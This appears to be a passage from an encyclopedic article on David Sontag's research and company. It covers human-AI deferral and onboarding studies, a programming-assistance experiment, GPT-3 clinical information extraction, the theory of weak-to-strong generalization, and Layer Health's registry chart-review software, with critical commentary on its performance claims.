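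Deferral also requires data on how the expert performs. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) designed methods that need fewer of the expert's predictions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Often the model only advises, and the person who makes the decisions has to judge when its advice is good. In a 2022 study, Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and Sontag showed people examples of a model's strengths and weaknesses and asked them to describe the patterns. Only half described them accurately, but those who did performed significantly better afterwards.

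Mozannar, Lee and colleagues therefore automated the descriptions in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI model too much or too little. A language model describes each group, and the algorithm looks for counterexamples to improve the description. During onboarding, people try a case from each group, find out whether they and the AI model were right, and then read the general rule.

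In the main experiment, online workers looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 images with a given kind of help:

| Condition | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| Full onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
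| Simpler onboarding, without the rules | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| Full onboarding plus advice on each image | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| Advice on each image only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |

"Advice" here means a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. Full onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with no onboarding, the only statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). It is less clear that the rules themselves were responsible, because the simpler onboarding came within 2.2 points of full onboarding and each of those two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

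Onboarding had no effect in a second experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice questions. They scored 53% alone, 75.0% with GPT-3.5's help and 74.4% with both help and onboarding. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that people had less to learn because GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than they were and its explanations often expressed uncertainty. Onboarding seems most promising when the person and the model are about equally good but make different mistakes.

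### Do better models make programmers faster?

Mozannar and Sontag then studied AI assistance in programming. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues tested whether models that score higher on coding tests also help people more. They gave 243 participants, 80% of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Participants worked without AI or with one of seven language models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered their questions in a chat window.

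Tasks took 400 seconds on average without help. GPT-3.5 cut that by 78 seconds, the larger of two CodeLlama models by 64 and GPT-4o by 60, but only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. The smaller CodeLlama model added 10 seconds. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because the session was so short.

Programmers tended to work faster with models that had higher test scores, but not in proportion to the scores. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama model on a standard coding test, yet its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. AI help appeared to reduce the time spent on data manipulation by 26% but increase the time spent on algorithm puzzles by 11%.

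People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's, although only the larger of the two saved time. This matters because companies can easily count accepted suggestions, while measuring time saved takes an experiment. The models in the study are now long out of date, and the tasks were much shorter than most real programming work, so the time savings are weak evidence about current tools.

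### Students and postdocs

Several of the group's members, including Halpern, Krishnan, Razavian and Shalit, began working with Sontag before the move to MIT. The table lists their later posts, taken from the Clinical Machine Learning Group's *Meet the Team* page. That page is undated, and some entries look old. For example, it lists Oberst as a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon and "incoming" at Johns Hopkins.

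| Person | Role | Main work with Sontag | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoni Halpern | Doctoral student | Anchors | Google Research |
| Narges Razavian | Postdoc | Predicting disease from lab tests and insurance claims | NYU School of Medicine |
| Rahul Krishnan | Doctoral student | Neural networks that model changes over time | University of Toronto |
| Uri Shalit | Postdoc | Treatment effects | Technion |
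| Fredrik Johansson | Postdoc | Treatment effects, unequal errors | Chalmers University of Technology |
| Irene Chen | Doctoral student | Unequal errors, finding subtypes of disease | UC Berkeley and UCSF |
| Michael Oberst | Doctoral student | Checking causal analyses, models that stay reliable when conditions change | Johns Hopkins |
| Hussein Mozannar | Doctoral student | Deferral and onboarding | Microsoft Research |
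| Monica Agrawal | Doctoral student | Extracting facts from clinical notes | Duke University |

Yoon Kim, who worked on the character-based language model as a master's student, is now on the MIT faculty. Agrawal also co-founded Layer Health with Sontag.

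## Language models, weak teachers and Layer Health

After anchors, large language models offered another way to deal with the shortage of labels. These are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and a user can give them a new task by describing it in plain English, sometimes with an example or two.

### Extracting facts from notes

Sontag and four co-authors tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 models could extract facts from medical text without special training in medicine, in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022). They wrote the instructions using five examples per task, and gave the model either one worked example or none. A short program then converted the model's reply into a structured answer, such as a list of drugs.

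| Task | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the meaning of an abbreviation | 86% correct | 71% for a model trained on millions of clinical notes |
| Identify the treatments compared in a trial | 17 of 20 abstracts | 7 of 20 for a model trained on 4,800 labeled abstracts |
| List the drugs in a note | Found 90%; 92% of its answers were right | Found 73%; 67% of its answers were right (standard text-analysis software) |
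| Say whether each drug is active, discontinued or neither | 89% correct | 86% for a language model trained on 20 labeled extracts |

The abbreviation result is less impressive than it looks, because always picking the most common meaning gives 79%. GPT-3 also tended to produce an answer when there was none. When asked to list discontinued drugs for a patient who had none, it usually listed active ones. Asking for each drug and its status together avoided this problem.

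These models are now obsolete, and the drug tests used only 105 short extracts each. The study matters historically because it showed that a model given a few examples could do tasks that had previously required thousands of labels.

On the podcast Impact AI, Sontag explained why language models made chart review workable across hospitals. His group's earlier models, trained on perhaps 20,000 labeled patients from one hospital, often failed elsewhere, even in other departments of the same hospital, because each department writes notes differently. A language model has already learned from textbooks and websites how people express medical ideas, so it can handle wording that is new to a particular project.

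The 2022 study supports only part of this account. Its clinical notes came mainly from four hospitals affiliated with one university, and Agrawal and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have tested several hospital systems at different times.

They tested transfer to one other collection of hospital notes. Privacy rules kept them from sending those notes to OpenAI, so they used GPT-3's answers on the public notes to train a smaller model that they could run themselves. It scored 78% on the second collection, compared with 74% for a model trained on notes from that source. On the public notes it scored 90%, four points better than GPT-3, even though its training data included GPT-3's mistakes.

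### When a student beats its teacher

A pseudolabel is a label that comes from a rule or another model instead of a human expert, and it may be wrong. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known example, from 2023, in which a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. The subject interests AI safety researchers because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

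Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out conditions under which the student must improve on its teacher. OpenAI partly funded the work through a "Superalignment Fast" grant. The theory covers two effects:

- **Pseudolabel correction:** the student is more accurate than the teacher on the examples that the teacher labeled.
- **Coverage expansion:** the student also does well on examples that the teacher left unlabeled.

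Their test case was sorting movie reviews into positive and negative. The teacher was a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It labels only 6% of reviews, and among those it mislabels 11% of the truly negative reviews and 33% of the truly positive ones.

A student does not always improve on the rule it learns from. If it only weighs individual words, it can copy the rule exactly and learn nothing else. In the experiment, such a student was right on 50.1% of all reviews, about the same as random guessing. A second student used SentenceBERT, a network that turns text into numbers reflecting its meaning. It reached 81.8% with the same weak labels and 89.4% with true labels.

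### Neighbors, expansion and robustness

The theory gives each example a neighborhood of similar examples, here the paraphrases of a review. Suppose a reviewer calls a movie "an incredible burden". The rule wrongly labels this review positive, but it correctly labels a paraphrase that says "a horrible burden" negative. A student is robust on a review if it gives the review and its neighbors the same label. A robust student that has learned the correct label for the paraphrase will therefore also label the original correctly, which corrects the teacher's mistake.

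Expansion, written *c*, measures how well the neighborhoods connect reviews the teacher labeled correctly to those it mislabeled. It applies to any large group of correctly labeled reviews that the student might robustly get right. If such a group makes up 90% of the correctly labeled reviews and *c* is 0.8, at least 72% of the mislabeled reviews have a neighbor in it.

To see how this limits the student's errors, consider only the truly negative reviews that the teacher labeled. Let *α* be the teacher's error rate, *r* the share of its mistakes that the student corrects, and *n* the rate at which the student makes new mistakes. Then

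$$\text{true error}=n+\alpha(1-r),\qquad \text{error on the weak labels}=n+\alpha r.$$

The second quantity is how often the student disagrees with the teacher. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\text{true error}=\text{error on the weak labels}+\alpha(1-2r).$$

For a fully robust student, the theorem's conditions ensure that it gets at least three quarters of the correctly labeled reviews right. Expansion then means that it corrects at least 0.75*c* of the teacher's mistakes, so

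$$\text{true error}\le\text{error on the weak labels}+\alpha(1-1.5c).$$

For negative reviews (label 0), this gives 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848) ≈ 0.09, which is below the teacher's error of 0.11. The paper also has a tighter bound.

| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, *α* | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's error on the weak labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
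| Simple bound on the true error | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Tighter bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's true error, worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For positive reviews, expansion is weaker and the bound on the student's error is above the teacher's error of 0.33, so the theory does not guarantee that the student will improve on the teacher. The student's worst run did not beat the teacher, but its average accuracy over the five runs was slightly higher, at 69.1% to the teacher's 67.1%. Lang and colleagues concluded that their theory can distinguish the two cases, which is a little generous, because an upper bound above the teacher's error does not predict that the student will fail to improve.

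A second theorem covers the 94% of reviews that the teacher left unlabeled. It assumes these reviews have neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones. The bounds on the student's error were 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones. Its worst errors were 0.16 and 0.29, both better than guessing.

Real students are not fully robust. The theory improves on earlier work by allowing for students that give most, but not all, reviews the same label as most of their neighbors, which adds a term to the bound. But Lang and colleagues left this term out when they calculated the values in the table. If the student were not robust on 10% of the negative reviews, the simple bound would rise from 0.09 to 0.12, above the teacher's error, and the tighter one from 0.05 to 0.07.

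The measurements of expansion are also approximate. The theorem requires the lowest value of *c* over every student that training might produce, which is too hard to compute. The researchers instead trained five students and used the lowest value they saw, so the real minimum could be lower. Their check also used true labels, which someone relying on a weak teacher would usually not have. With one dataset and a two-word rule as the teacher, the experiment shows that the theory can work in a simple case, but it provides little evidence about whether people could supervise a much more capable AI system.

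### Theory since 2024

Later researchers agree that something must stop the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, but they give different accounts of what that is. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tied the student's gain to how far its predictions differ from the teacher's. They found that improvement is more likely when the student approximates an average over possible teachers, and that making the student larger can help.

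Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, noted that most theory had used abstract frameworks or very simple models. They analyzed a small neural network, the student, learning from a simpler one, the teacher. With plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but training it for too long could make it worse. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) also relies on stopping early, and derives explicit formulas for both models' errors. In its setting, the student learns the useful parts of the teacher's answers, while the rest of the student barely changes from its starting values.

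*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* questions whether the student needs to be stronger than its teacher. It studies a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and can't copy it exactly only because it has too few examples. None of this contradicts the 2024 theorem, but it suggests that neighborhoods are only one of several possible explanations.

### Founding Layer Health

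Sontag had worked with the emergency physician Steven Horng since 2011. In Healthcare Innovation's *Layer Health’s AI Chart Review Driving Clinical Research, Registries*, he recalled that he and his students had been unpaid employees at Beth Israel Deaconess. They would install an algorithm on the second floor, go down to the first to watch doctors and nurses use it, then return to change it. One early system warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They came to think that slightly better predictions mattered less than getting the right information to clinicians at the right time.

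Finding it required chart review, and so did the group's research on treatment effects. In those studies, research assistants often read charts for months before analysis could start. Sontag told Impact AI that chart review was the slowest part of everything the group wanted to build.

Layer Health launched publicly in November 2023 with $4 million from GV (Google Ventures), General Catalyst and Inception Health, the investment arm of the Wisconsin health system Froedtert. Sontag, Horng and Monica Agrawal founded it with Divya Gopinath, a machine learning engineer, and Luke Murray, a specialist in how people use computers. In March 2025, the company announced another $21 million in a round led by Define Ventures (Layer Health, 2025).

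Sontag went on leave from MIT in 2023. In 2026, he was still listed as a professor on his own website but as "Visiting Scientist" in the EECS directory. Neither of those pages nor CSAIL's listing mentions a resignation.

The company's main business so far is clinical registries, the shared databases to which hospitals report standardized patient data to compare quality of care. Utah-based Intermountain Health invested in the company in June 2025. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Intermountain Invests in Layer Health Data Abstraction Platform* (2025), Intermountain planned to use the software across 33 hospitals, starting with stroke, bariatric surgery and cardiovascular disease. In December, Layer Health (2025) announced an agreement with Johns Hopkins Medicine for surgical and cancer registries.

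Banner Health, which has 33 hospitals in six states, followed on November 19, 2026. EconoTimes' *Banner Health Plans To Bring Registry Work In-House With Layer Health* (2026) reports that Banner invested an undisclosed amount and plans to use the software for more than a dozen registries, replacing outsourced work. The announcement did not specify how many Banner hospitals will use the software.

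### How nurses check the answers

The surgical registry NSQIP has about 300 questions per patient, covering risk factors, the operation and later complications. Answering even a simple-looking registry question, such as when a patient's cancer was diagnosed, may require comparing an abnormal lab test, a scan, a biopsy and the biopsy result, and then applying a registry's definition of a diagnosis.

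Layer Health loads the registry's questions and guidelines into its software, and a language model searches the patient's whole record for the answers. *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* (Pennic, 2026) describes the form that staff then see, which links each suggested answer to highlighted passages in the original record. A nurse can check the passages and accept or change the answer without reading hundreds of pages.

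Each hospital also tests the software before relying on it. Intermountain planned to test it first on past cases that its staff had already reviewed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intermountain makes strategic investment in Layer Health to improve chart review*. In a second stage, nurses would use the software on new cases and correct its answers.

Once the software is in use, a sudden rise in corrections can be a sign that something has changed, such as the hospital's record system. Sontag told Impact AI that the company can also have nurses answer a random sample of questions without seeing the AI's suggestions. This helps because a nurse who sees a plausible answer may accept it too easily, and the software would then look more accurate than it is if judged by corrections alone.

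Layer Health's *Clinical Registry Automation* also offers a service that gradually moves from human review toward automated submission once the system reaches a required accuracy threshold for each field. This resembles Sontag's research on deferral, but it applies to whole questions instead of individual patients.

### What the performance figures are worth

In its March 2025 funding announcement, Layer Health said its software had cut chart review time at Froedtert by more than 65%, but it did not give the number of charts or explain how the time was measured. On its website, the company promises work that is "50-60%+" faster with at least 98% accuracy. Pennic reports time savings above 70% at other health systems, also without details.

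An accuracy of 98% is hard to interpret on its own. If it applies to each answer, a patient with 300 answers would have about six wrong ones. If only 2% of patients have a complication, software that always answers "no" is 98% accurate on that question but misses every case.

The most informative test so far was a pilot with the American Cancer Society. The Society compared the AI's answers with its existing ones from manual chart review, which Layer Health had not seen, and judged the disagreements. Sontag told Healthcare Innovation that both the AI and the human reviewers had made mistakes, and that the Society found the AI performed as well as or better than the reviewers. The test was well designed, but the result is Sontag's account of a pilot with a limited number of patients, and he gave no error rates.

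Before the March 2025 funding round, Sontag told Impact AI, speaking of the company's most advanced models, "None of them are published." No independent evaluation of the product appears to have been published since, and EconoTimes noted that the Banner announcement contained no independent performance figures. Several health systems that use the product, including Froedtert, Intermountain and Banner, have also invested in the company, so their praise is not independent either.

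Cleveland Clinic and another company, Dyania Health, provided more detailed evidence in a study of AI chart review published in a medical journal in 2026. According to AJMC's *AI-Driven Chart Review Improves Identification of ATTR-CM Trial Candidates* (2026), the system screened 1,476 records in a week to find candidates for a heart disease trial, and its eligibility decisions were 96.2% accurate. The study was not independent of the vendor, but outsiders can at least examine its methods.

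### Views on safe deployment

Layer Health said in its launch announcement that "AI will make mistakes" and that language models are not a cure-all for healthcare. Sontag similarly told Impact AI that not everything in healthcare requires AI or would benefit from it, and that some problems call for a change in how people work.

He also expects clinical differences to be a larger source of bias in the company's models than demographic ones such as race or sex. Hospitals within one health system may keep records differently, and a model may do better on cancer surgery than on joint surgery. He plans to look for these gaps first and then investigate their causes, which he thinks would also reveal demographic differences. He offered no data for this prediction, and his approach could miss a model that treats two groups unequally within the same hospital and type of surgery. The 2022 study he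 co-wrote recommended reporting results separately by race and socioeconomic status as well as by disease stage and place of care.

Sontag prefers testing at each hospital to a single central test, because the final answer depends on the nurses as well as the software. He told Healthcare Innovation that AI needs more checks as it gets closer to patients, so the company started with quality reporting while working toward tools that inform care directly. Planned uses include helping decide where a patient should have surgery and prompting doctors to follow treatment guidelines. Errors in these tools could affect a patient's treatment, whereas registry errors mainly distort a hospital's statistics.

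In these interviews, Sontag discusses AI in healthcare, but not the wider risks of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it. The OpenAI grant is not evidence of his views on either subject.
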